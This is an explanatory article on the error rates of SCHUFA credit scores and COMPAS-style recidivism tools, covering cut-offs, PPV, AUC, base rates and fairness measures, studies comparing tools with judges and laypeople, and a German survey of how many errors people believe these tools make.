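# Do people underestimate the errors of credit scores and recidivism predictions?

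## What counts as an error when a machine predicts default or reoffending?

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to pay what they owe. A recidivism tool produces a similar number for how likely someone in the criminal justice system is to offend again. Banks, phone companies and landlords check credit scores before they sign a contract. Judges, probation officers and parole boards, especially in the United States, consult recidivism tools when they decide whom to release and how closely to supervise them. Both numbers are forecasts based on how similar people behaved in the past, and they are often wrong.

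Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often the public thinks credit scores and recidivism predictions are wrong. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany and reached the conclusion in their title. Testing that conclusion requires a definition of an error. The tools range from tables of points to machine-learning models, and most recidivism tools in use are of the simpler sort, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges. Errors are hard to define for either kind because the definition depends on what the numbers mean and what people do with them.

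### What goes in and what comes out

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, says it holds data on about 68 million people. That is nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. The data come from public registers of debtors and insolvencies and from firms that do business with SCHUFA, such as banks, mail-order shops, and phone and energy companies. SCHUFA (2023) says it assigns each person to a statistical group of people who had similar records in the past, and bases its forecast on past experience with that group.

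In March 2026 SCHUFA announced a new score that consumers can recalculate themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, an article on a German technology site, lists the points for each. A clean payment record brings 264 points, twenty years at the same address bring 94, a mortgage brings 55, and a year without applying for a current account or credit card brings 117. SCHUFA then sorts the totals into classes: "excellent" from 776 points, "good" from 709, "acceptable" from 642 and "sufficient" below that. About 62% of people fall into the top class. Roughly 8% have an unpaid default on file. SCHUFA calculates no score for them and tells the requesting company only that the default exists.

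No single error rate describes "the SCHUFA score", because SCHUFA has several scores. Only about a quarter of the firms that bought the older industry scores use the new one so far, and SCHUFA is running the old ones alongside it until the end of 2028. According to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026), journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found further models, including a separate one for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that firms can also get extra creditworthiness data on request, though SCHUFA disputes the criticism that this makes it less transparent than it claims. Having more than one model makes statistical sense, since a person's chance of repaying a mortgage may differ from their chance of paying a mail-order bill on time.

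COMPAS is a software package that the US company Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed in 1998. It contains dozens of scales, and the best known predicts general recidivism. In the version for New York State probation departments, the inputs to that scale are the person's age, age at first arrest, rate of past arrests, and scores for criminal involvement, substance abuse and problems with education or work, according to an evaluation for the state (Lansing, 2012, *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*).

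COMPAS gives each person a decile score from 1 to 10, which ranks their risk against a comparison group of offenders. The maker's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), compares this to the way insurers rate drivers. Someone who scores 4 is rated less risky than 60% of the group and more risky than 30% of it. The agency using the software chooses the group, so the same answers can produce different scores in different places. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, a sample of the printout that an official receives, shows the deciles for violence, recidivism and failure to appear in court under the headings low, medium and high.

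Neither a decile score nor a SCHUFA score directly states a probability. A decile of 8 ranks a person against others but doesn't show what share of people with that score go on to offend. SCHUFA used to express its scores as percentages and says it switched to points for clarity. The points are easier to add up, but a consumer with 695 points can't tell from the score alone what share of people with that score default.

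Neither company makes the final decision. SCHUFA says it supplies information and the lender or shop alone decides, usually knowing other facts such as income. COMPAS scores go to pretrial services, courts and probation departments, and the manual supports using professional judgment alongside them. The makers of COMPAS designed its risk scales to identify groups at high risk, "not a particular high-risk individual" (quoted in Rebitschek et al.). Officials still use the scales to classify individuals.

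### An error needs a cut-off

If a model gives a man a 65% chance of reoffending and he does not reoffend, this one case can't show that the forecast was wrong, because the model also implied that 35 of 100 such men would not reoffend. A prediction can be wrong in the ordinary sense only when someone sets a cutoff score and treats everyone on one side of it as a future offender or defaulter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 45% or a 20% chance should count as a positive prediction, and whether the cutoff should be lower for violent crime. They treat the choice as a matter of values that data can't settle.

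Once a tool has a cutoff for flagging people as future defaulters or reoffenders, it can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person who is flagged but would not have defaulted or reoffended. A false negative, or miss, is a person who is not flagged but does default or reoffend.

Brisha Borden, whose case ProPublica (2016), a US investigative newsroom, made famous, is an example of a false positive. She and a friend took a child's bike and scooter that were sitting outside. COMPAS gave her an 8, and she did not reoffend. With the line at 8 or at 5, she is a false positive. With the line at 9, the same woman with the same score is a correct prediction. The consumer federation's report has a German counterpart, a man who said he had more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds and no debts, and whose new SCHUFA score was 695. A lender that turned away everyone below "good" would refuse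 him, and a lender that accepted "acceptable" would not. (He is one of a set of striking complaints, and vzbv warns that such cases can't show how common the problem is.)

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lansing followed 16,303 people on probation in New York State, outside New York City, and counted how many were arrested again within two years. The rates were 16.9% for people at low risk, 32.7% at medium risk and 53.8% at high risk. As a rough illustration, these rates can be applied to 1,000 such people, of whom 400 are assumed to score low, 300 medium and 300 high. This split is based on the maker's usual cut-offs and on Lansing's finding that each decile held about a tenth of the cases.

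| | Flag only high risk (8–10) | Flag medium and high risk (5–10) |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 161 | 259 |
| False positives | 139 | 341 |
| Misses | 166 | 68 |
| Sensitivity | 49% | 79% |
| Specificity | 79% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 43% |

The tool is identical in both columns. Lowering the line from 8 to 5 prevents 98 misses and costs 202 additional false positives.

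The last three rows are the standard ways to express such results. Sensitivity is the share of actual reoffenders (or defaulters) whom the tool flags, which is 161 of 327 in the left-hand column. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag, 534 of 673. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who did reoffend, 161 of 300. The base rate is the share of all assessed people who reoffend or default, here 327 of 1,000.

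A cut-off can be set without weighing the two kinds of mistake against each other. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) explains the low band of the failure-to-appear scale by saying that scores of 1 to 4 are clearly lower than average. That explanation is about rank and doesn't address how many people it would be acceptable to detain wrongly to prevent one missed court date.

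Error rates depend on the cut-off, so researchers often report a measure that doesn't require one, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lansing's figure for New York was 0.71, so the scale gives the reoffender the higher score in about 71 of 100 such pairs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is useful for comparing tools, but a defendant or borrower can't learn from it how many mistakes the tool makes at the cut-off their judge or bank uses.

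It also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, which is called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk reoffend. A tool can rank people well and still overestimate everyone's risk. It can also be accurate on average but not for a particular group. Lansing found that actual and expected rearrest rates matched closely across the deciles, but that the scale substantially overestimated the risk of people from their mid-forties onward.

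### The same error rates, two very different results

Even with a fixed cut-off and known error rates, "wrong 20% of the time" can describe very different situations. Suppose a credit score and a recidivism tool each miss 20% of the people they should flag and wrongly flag 20% of the people they should leave alone. These rates are invented to make the two equally good. The base rates are the ones Rebitschek and colleagues use. In the German credit data, 2.1% of people default within one year, and in a study of COMPAS, 30.6% of offenders reoffended within four years. The following table is calculated from these rates and rounded to whole people.

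| | 1,000 borrowers | 1,000 offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Will default or reoffend | 21 | 306 |
| … and the tool flags them | 17 | 245 |
| … and the tool misses them | 4 | 61 |
| Will not default or reoffend | 979 | 694 |
| … but the tool flags them | 196 | 139 |
| … and the tool leaves them alone | 783 | 555 |
| Positive predictive value | 17 of 213, about 8% | 245 of 384, about 64% |

If a bank refused everyone the credit tool flagged, 92 of every 100 people it refused would have paid. Of every 100 people the recidivism tool flagged, 36 would not have reoffended. The credit tool's share of errors is so high because the base rate of default is low. Defaulters are so rare that a fifth of the reliable borrowers is far more people than four fifths of the defaulters.

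In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With these error rates, a flag multiplies the odds of default or reoffending by four, because the tool flags 80% of the people who go on to default or reoffend and 20% of those who don't. A flag raises the odds that a borrower will default from 21 to 979 to only 84 to 979. It raises the odds that an offender will reoffend from 306 to 694 to 1,224 to 694, which is well above even. To raise the credit tool's PPV to 50% at the same sensitivity, its makers would have to cut false positives from 196 to 17 per 1,000 borrowers, a false positive rate below 2%.

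The overall share of correct predictions is 80% in both columns, so it doesn't show any of this. A useless tool that never flagged anyone would have a higher share, because it would be right about 979 of the 1,000 borrowers, or 97.9%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about arrestees and call accuracy in this sense a coarse and often misleading measure.

Which measure matters depends on who uses it. Rebitschek and colleagues argue that the number that matters to the person affected is the chance that their own result is correct, which is the PPV for someone the tool has flagged. A developer or regulator may prefer sensitivity and specificity because they don't depend on the base rate as directly as the PPV does. Someone who hears "20% errors" and pictures 20 wrong refusals in every 100 refusals is thinking of a different quantity from the one in the table. In the credit example,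 the actual number of wrong refusals per 100 is more than four times as high.

### The truth is measured badly too

The example has so far assumed that we know who defaulted and who reoffended. In practice this information has many gaps, which affect any estimate of how often a tool errs.

Recidivism tools predict events in official records. For the general recidivism scale of COMPAS, Northpointe counted any arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. Other studies use new convictions or failure to appear in court. All of these measures miss people who reoffend without getting caught. A correct prediction that such a person would reoffend is counted as a false positive, and a wrong prediction that they wouldn't is counted as correct. If 30 of the 139 false positives in the table had committed crimes that the police never solved, the true PPV would be 72% instead of 64%. Records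 can also overstate reoffending, since an arrest does not prove that the person committed a crime.

Default is defined more firmly than reoffending, but what counts still depends on the reporting rules. A company may report an unpaid bill to SCHUFA if, among other conditions, the customer has not disputed it and has not paid after at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks old. A customer who pays after the first reminder therefore does not count as a default, and neither does one who refuses to pay and says why. According to a study reported by idw, a German science news service, a recorded default influences lenders more than the score does, and a wrong entry can shut someone out of the credit market.

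A harder problem is that the decision can prevent anyone from observing the outcome. Nobody learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan the bank refused, or whether a defendant detained until trial would have offended or missed court if released. This also limits the data used to build the tools. The developers of COMPAS built its pretrial scale on 2,831 felony defendants from Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been released, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). The data therefore don't show how detained defendants would have behaved, and those were presumably the ones who worried judges most.

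A false negative tends to be discovered, because the loan goes bad or the released person is arrested. A false positive that leads to refusal or detention stays hidden, because the person never gets the chance to repay the loan or stay out of trouble. A loan officer or judge who learns only from experience will therefore see false negatives far more often than false positives. The same is probably true of the public, which hears about crimes committed by people on release.

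Decisions can also change the outcomes that are recorded. Northpointe offers COMPAS partly as a guide to treatment and supervision, which should make reoffending less likely. If a high-risk person gets this help and doesn't reoffend, the case counts as a false positive, even though the person might have reoffended without it. In credit, a poor score may make default more likely, because lenders use SCHUFA's information to set interest rates as well as to accept or refuse applicants, and a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay.

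Researchers can still calculate meaningful error rates by comparing a tool's forecasts with recorded outcomes among people who were released or who got the loan, and they can try to estimate outcomes for everyone else. But a published error rate always refers to a particular outcome, over a particular period, among people whose outcomes someone could observe.

### Belief, tolerance and reliance

When people say that the public does or doesn't trust algorithms, "trust" can mean at least three different things, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

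One thing to measure is how often people believe the tool errs. The German survey asked respondents to imagine 100 people who are actually insolvent and say how many of them SCHUFA mistakenly assesses as solvent. The answer is the respondent's estimated error, which researchers can compare with the actual rate, as far as it is known. A respondent whose estimate is too low underestimates the tool's errors and therefore overestimates its accuracy, and one whose estimate is too high does the reverse.

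The same respondents also said how many of those 100 people, at most, they would accept SCHUFA misjudging. This accepted error is a standard that each person sets, so no measurement can prove it false, although it may be that no existing tool or human expert can meet it. It can also differ from the error a person believes a tool makes. For example, someone can believe that a tool misjudges 25 people in 100 but accept no more than 5.

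Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the tool's advice. A survey about beliefs can't measure it. In the study that idw reported, lenders gave less weight to credit bureau data when the applicant was already a customer of the bank, and online shops gave it more weight when they hardly knew the buyer. Both may have thought the bureau equally accurate, but the banks had more information of their own. A judge may likewise think a risk score accurate and still override its recommendation, because sentencing also involves deterrence and retribution. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi strictly separate the quality of a prediction from its effect on the judge, and note that a very accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely ignore it.

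SCHUFA maintains that its customers make the decisions, but in December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision when it largely determines whether a person gets a contract. People affected can then demand that a human review the result. According to vzbv's summary of the ruling, the test is how much weight the company gives to the score, so it applies however accurate the score is.

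## How often are the tools wrong, and are human experts wrong less often?

Researchers have many times checked the accuracy of recidivism tools against what people later did, mostly in the United States, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize the main results. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of six tools for decisions before trial, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a table of points for nine factors. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Fazel and colleagues (2022) reviewed nine tools for sentencing and found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. Both extremes came from studies of 500 people or fewer. In the larger studies, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

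An older meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues (2012) covered 68 studies in thirteen countries. The average AUC was 0.66 for crime in general, 0.72 for violent crime and 0.74 for sexual crime. Flags for violent or sexual crime aren't necessarily right more often, because these crimes are rarer, and a low base rate lowers the PPV even when the tool ranks people better.

Rebitschek and colleagues compared their respondents' guesses with an AUC of 0.68 for the general recidivism scale of COMPAS, which they took from a 2009 study by Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret. They describe the evidence on COMPAS as independent, but Tim Brennan co-founded Northpointe, the company that developed it, as ProPublica reported in 2016. The connection probably matters little here, because Lansing found a slightly higher AUC, 0.71, in an evaluation for New York State, and both figures are within the range that Desmarais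 and colleagues found.

Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS concluded that it works much like a linear regression, which adds up weighted factors. Machine learning can pick up more complicated patterns, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations on crime data give mixed results on whether machine learning predicts better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this is because it gains most from rich data such as images, sound or text, while recidivism tools use only a short list of facts, such as age, criminal record, pending charges and employment. If they are right, a better formula won't raise the AUCs much without better data.

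Very few of the validation studies report calibration, and few discuss how problems in the data, such as unreported crimes, might distort the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in predictions of missed court dates, which depend less on how many police officers a place has. They conclude that the evidence can't yet show which tool predicts best, or how well any of them would do in a new setting.

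### SCHUFA's own figure

There is less evidence on SCHUFA's scores, and it comes from the company itself. In a 2019 publication, SCHUFA reported an AUC of 0.81 for its bank score, which Rebitschek and colleagues used as their benchmark for credit. They say they have no evidence that SCHUFA inflated the figure. If it did, the public overestimates the score's accuracy even more than the study's results suggest.

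An AUC depends partly on who is in the sample, so SCHUFA's 0.81 and COMPAS's 0.68 don't prove that SCHUFA has the better model. SCHUFA scores people from nearly the whole adult population, including many with spotless records who are easy to rank. COMPAS ranks people who are already in the criminal justice system and therefore resemble each other more.

The figure also describes an old model. SCHUFA developed its industry scores in 2016 from 2014 data, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a report on the company's plans for a successor. The old method used about 250 data attributes, while the score that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026 uses twelve criteria, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. He warns that the reduction may make the score less predictive and advises lenders to check whether they need other data as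 well.

SCHUFA maintains that the new score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. Before the launch, Andre Muhle, a department head at SCHUFA, told journalists that accuracy would stay about level, because more recent data would make the score better at separating good risks from bad ones, while dropping factors that are hard to explain would make it worse. The company kept logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and ruled out complex AI models because they are harder to explain. Nobody can compare SCHUFA's general assurances with the old score's AUC or with the public's estimates, so they can't replace an AUC for the new score.

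SCHUFA did publish figures on how the change affected people's scores, and Huertas reports that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down. These percentages measure how much the two models agree, not how often either is right, since both could misjudge the same people. The later payments of the 17% who changed class would show which model had judged them better.

The old figure still has some practical relevance because SCHUFA expects only about half of its customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. Lenders can also improve on either score with extra data that SCHUFA sells. This data covers up to 40 characteristics, such as the number of existing loans, according to *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the German trade publication IT Finanzmagazin. A bank's final forecast may therefore differ in accuracy from the SCHUFA score.

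A single AUC can also hide differences in accuracy between people with long and short credit records. vzbv received a complaint from a 22-year-old who said the new score treats the normal circumstances of his age as risks. Another consumer objected that people who never needed a credit card lose out too. People with short records may default more often, so a low score for them isn't necessarily a mistake. But if many of them get similar scores, the score can't separate the reliable payers from the unreliable ones. Testing this would require separate AUCs for people with short and long records. SCHUFA says the new score rises faster after reliable payments, which could help younger people, but that makes it more accurate only if the people who benefit go on to pay.

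### From an AUC to mistakes per hundred

Researchers publish AUCs, but the German respondents gave their answers as mistakes per 100 people. Comparing the two requires a conversion. Rebitschek and colleagues assumed that a tool misses reoffenders at the same rate at which it wrongly flags others. On a chart of sensitivity against the false positive rate, this gives a single point, which they connected to the two corners with straight lines. The area under those lines is simply the average of sensitivity and specificity:

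AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

If the two error rates are equal, each is 1 − AUC. COMPAS would then miss 32 of 100 reoffenders and wrongly flag 32 of 100 people who don't reoffend. SCHUFA's bank score would miss 19 of 100 people who default and wrongly flag 19 of 100 who don't.

This conversion makes the tools look better than they are. A published AUC usually covers many cut-offs, and the full curve bulges out above the two straight lines. Part of the area comes from that bulge, so at any single cut-off the average of sensitivity and specificity is lower than the AUC. A common textbook assumption is that the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders form two bell curves of equal width. The equal error rate is then:

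error rate = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The table below applies both conversions to the published figures. Each error figure is both the number of misses per 100 actual reoffenders or defaulters and the number of false positives per 100 other people.

| | AUC | Errors per 100 (straight lines) | Errors per 100 (bell curves) |
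|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial tools, Desmarais and colleagues | 0.64–0.73 | 27–36 | 33–40 |
| Sentencing tools, larger studies, Fazel and colleagues | 0.57–0.75 | 25–43 | 32–45 |
| COMPAS, as used in the German survey | 0.68 | 32 | 37 |
| SCHUFA bank score, self-reported | 0.81 | 19 | 27 |

Lansing's New York data allow a rough check. With an AUC of 0.71, the straight lines imply 29 errors per 100 and the bell curves imply 35. The bell curves come much closer to the illustration based on Lansing's rearrest rates, in which the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 36% at both cut-offs.

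Reasonable benchmarks are therefore 32 to 37 errors of each kind per 100 for COMPAS and 19 to 27 for the old SCHUFA bank score. The choice of conversion can change whether people appear to underestimate errors. Someone who guesses 25 per 100 for SCHUFA is too pessimistic if the benchmark is 19 and slightly too optimistic if it is 27.

These rates also imply how often a flag would be right. With the bell-curve figures and the base rates from the German study, COMPAS would flag about 450 of 1,000 offenders, and about 193 of them would reoffend, a PPV of 43%. The SCHUFA score would flag roughly 280 of 1,000 borrowers, of whom about 15 would default. A real lender would flag far fewer people and miss more defaults, because no bank would want to turn away so many good customers.

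### Laypeople against COMPAS

Even a tool that errs a third of the time could improve on judges if judges err more often. Nobody has directly measured how often unaided judges mispredict reoffending, because judges announce decisions and rarely state a forecast. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use research on how judges reason as a first baseline. In experiments with written cases, judges have neglected base rates and let an arbitrary starting number influence their judgment (anchoring). Chen and colleagues (2016) found signs in real decisions that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy. After a run of similar decisions, the judges became more likely to decide the other way, as if the cases had to balance out.

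Judges also seem to use less information than they claim. In an experiment on bail decisions, Dhami and Ayton (2001) found that a rule with only two factors best described what 75.5% of participants did. Dhami (2003) found the same pattern in data from two British courts.

None of this proves that judges predict badly. Simple rules can be surprisingly accurate, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, drawing on earlier work by Gigerenzer, who co-wrote the German survey. Judges also notice relevant things that no tool records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But they notice irrelevant things too, such as a defendant's manner, and they get tired. Only comparing judges' predictions with the tools' can show whether the extra information outweighs the distractions.

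Dressel and Farid (2018) compared the recidivism tool COMPAS with laypeople. They recruited participants online, gave them short descriptions of defendants with facts such as age and criminal history, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants did roughly as well as COMPAS, so courts have little reason to pay for its predictions.

Dressel and Farid told participants immediately after each prediction whether it was correct, so they could learn from the feedback. A judge, by contrast, has to wait months to learn how a released defendant behaved. Lin and colleagues (2020) and Biswas and colleagues (2020) found considerably lower human accuracy in experiments without immediate feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think Dressel and Farid's design probably produced the laypeople's good performance.

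Goel and colleagues (2021) point out that participants in such experiments have another advantage, which is that they see only relevant facts, in the same format for every case. A judge has to work through police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments with no fixed structure. The experiments fairly test how well people predict from the kind of data a tool uses, but not how well judges predict in court, where there is more useful information and also more noise.

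### Real judges against algorithms

Comparisons with real judges have to infer the judges' forecasts from their decisions, which creates two problems. First, no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Second, a judge may jail someone for a reason unrelated to risk, such as deserved punishment, so a decision that looks like a poor forecast may not reflect a forecast.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with both problems unusually carefully in a study of bail decisions in New York City. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the law there lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again, so other motives should matter less. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and lenient judges release people whom strict judges would jail, so researchers can observe how such people behave. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants,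 and for these the team ran simulations under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen that was missing from the data.

They then trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct, mainly missed court dates, and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed it. Jailing the same number of people would have reduced misconduct by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in misconduct. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

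The judges' main weakness was inconsistency. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a model that only imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual practice consistently.

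This is good evidence that a consistent statistical model can improve on bail judges, but weaker evidence for the tools courts have, because the researchers built their own model. The size of the gain also depends on assumptions. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data while assuming less about what judges are trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's where those mistakes occur led to better results. Replacing all their decisions was better only under some views about how to weigh detention against misconduct.

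Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that judges did better than the PSA, which courts do use. They compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges working without it, using data from a randomised trial in which judges chose between release on a signature, a small cash bail and a large one. The recommendations misclassified more people and had a higher false positive rate, meaning that they more often called for cash bail for people who would not have reoffended without it.

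The two findings are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model that would jail the same number of people, so differences in strictness couldn't explain the model's gain. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as issued, which depend on both a score and a cut-off. A harsher cut-off adds false positives, and it usually adds mistakes overall when most people don't reoffend. In this trial, the main outcomes occurred in only about 30% of cases. The PSA might have matched the judges with a more lenient cut-off, but that doesn't help defendants whose judges receive the harsher recommendation.

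Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges there had always followed its advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The researchers assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same risk score. If judges imprison people partly because of warning signs that the score leaves out, the true rise in reoffending would be larger.

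Results also depend on which judges a researcher studies. Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some judges in a sample of 62 did better than an algorithm's recommendations, so an average across all judges hides differences between good and bad forecasters.

Comparing loan officers with credit scores would be difficult for similar reasons. It's unknown whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Loan officers also consider the size and length of the loan and what the bank could recover after a default, so a refusal doesn't always mean they expected the applicant to default. Many have already seen a credit score when they decide, which makes it hard to isolate their own judgment. Rebitschek and colleagues compared experts with algorithms for recidivism, job applications and health behaviour, but didn't ask respondents to estimate human errors in credit scoring.

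### Error rates by racial group

Average error rates can also hide differences between groups. ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and treated a score of 5 or higher as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had missed 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because black and white defendants who were flagged reoffended at similar rates.

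Both sides could be right because they were using different measures of fairness. ProPublica compared false positive and miss rates. Equality on both of these is known as equalized odds. Northpointe compared PPVs, and equality there is known as predictive parity. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool can't satisfy both. The reason follows from rearranging the formula for the PPV:

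false positive rate = sensitivity × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV)

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, and the tool's sensitivity and PPV are both 60% in each group. In group A, the tool flags 400 people, of whom 240 reoffend. The other 160 are false positives, or 27% of the 600 people who don't reoffend. In group B, it flags 200 people, of whom 120 reoffend. The other 80 are false positives, or 10% of the 800 people who don't reoffend. Raising group B's false positive rate to 27% would make the error rates equal, but then only about 36% of the people flagged in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A.

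A review's conclusions can depend on the measure it uses. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of pretrial tools and found that predictive validity was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies reported lower validity for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this assessment relies on predictive parity, and that a review of false positive and miss rates might have reached a different conclusion.

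The tools don't use race, but they do use age, and black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants. The recorded base rates may also be biased, because they partly reflect whom the police arrest. But removing a characteristic from a tool doesn't always make it fairer. Skeem and colleagues (2016) found that a tool that leaves out gender can overestimate women's risk of reoffending, because it gives them the same scores as men with similar records.

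## How many errors do people think the tools make?

COMPAS makes roughly 32 to 37 errors of each kind per 100 people, and SCHUFA's old bank score makes 19 to 27. Rebitschek and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of errors so they could compare the public's beliefs with the real figures. They had found eleven earlier surveys of how people see algorithms, but representative surveys had mostly measured attitudes or general understanding, and rarely how reliable people think the systems are.

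### How the German survey worked

The team asked its questions in the Innovation Sample of the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), a household survey that began in 2011. The panel randomly selects places, then people within those places. Interviewers visit every year and question all household members aged 16 or over. This reaches people whom other polls tend to miss, such as the very old and those who have little to do with technology. SOEP's documentation of the questions, *Consumers’ Beliefs and Trust in Predictive Analytics*, gives 2018 as the survey year, so the answers are three years older than the paper.

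The interviewers had eight minutes for this part and read every question aloud. They first illustrated the two types of error with an example about security scanners. Then they explained that SCHUFA estimates the solvency of everyone in Germany, which helps businesses and landlords decide who gets a phone contract, a flat or a loan. Respondents estimated how many of 100 insolvent people SCHUFA wrongly assesses as solvent, and then said how many such errors they would accept. Two matching questions covered false positives, meaning solvent people wrongly assessed as insolvent.

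Everyone got the credit questions. The team then randomly assigned half the respondents to questions about computer programs and half to questions about human experts, such as a personnel manager. Both halves got the same three scenarios in random order: picking suitable job applicants, predicting whether an offender will reoffend, and judging for a health insurer whether a customer lives healthily.

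In the computer half, interviewers named COMPAS in the recidivism question. They explained that the US justice system regularly reviews offenders for early release and that COMPAS assesses whether an offender will commit another crime within the next two years. Respondents pictured 100 offenders "who are actually at risk of recidivism" and estimated how many the program mistakenly assesses as not at risk. For false positives, they pictured 100 offenders who are not at risk and estimated how many it mistakenly assesses as at risk.

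This format has an advantage over asking how accurate COMPAS is, because each answer is an estimated miss rate or false positive rate. Respondents don't need to know how common reoffending is, and researchers can compare the answers with a tool's sensitivity and specificity.

### About one error in four

Across the four scenarios and both types of error, respondents thought about one in four of the algorithms' decisions was wrong. Their estimates were lowest for credit scoring. Only a few people believed that any algorithm was perfect. For recidivism, respondents expected very slightly more misses than false positives. They expected human experts to do about as well as the algorithms overall.

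To compare these beliefs with the tools' real performance, the team converted each person's two answers into a score on the same scale as an AUC. The score is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so someone who expects 10 misses and 30 false positives per 100 gets 0.80. The team counted respondents as approximately right if their score was within about 0.05 of the published AUC. In the table below, the shares for that group are calculated from the shares for the other two groups.

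| | Credit (SCHUFA) | Recidivism (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the comparison | 2,740 | 1,325 |
| Published AUC | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Average area from respondents' answers | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Overestimated accuracy | 45.5% (above 0.85) | 61.0% (above 0.73) |
| Approximately right | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Underestimated accuracy | 33.0% (below 0.76) | 24.9% (below 0.63) |

An average area of 0.80 means respondents expected 20 errors per 100 from SCHUFA, taking the two types together. They expected 25 per 100 from COMPAS.

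Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.17 for credit and 0.19 for recidivism. The credit average is almost exactly right only because two large groups erred in opposite directions. More people underestimated the errors than overestimated them, but the overestimates were further off on average.

An estimate of 20 misses and 20 false positives per 100 matches the error rates of the credit tool in the earlier example, where 92 of every 100 people refused would have paid. The interviewers didn't ask how often a flag is right, so we can't tell from the answers how many respondents realised this.

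### Who was too optimistic, and who too pessimistic?

People who underestimated SCHUFA's accuracy had less formal education than those who got it about right, and their households had about 500 euros less per month. They were more likely to be out of work, to have been unemployed at some time in the past ten years, and to report poor health. People who overestimated its accuracy were more likely to have completed college.

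The pattern for COMPAS was similar. People who underestimated its accuracy had less education, about 300 euros less household income and more past unemployment. People who overestimated it were more likely to have a degree and to work full time.

The youngest respondents (17 to 29) and households living on up to 1,500 euros a month expected the most errors in credit scores. But the people who overestimated the accuracy of recidivism predictions were on average five years younger than those whose estimates were about right. Young people therefore don't seem to distrust algorithms in general. They may have a reason to doubt SCHUFA in particular, since many of them have short credit records, but the survey didn't test this.

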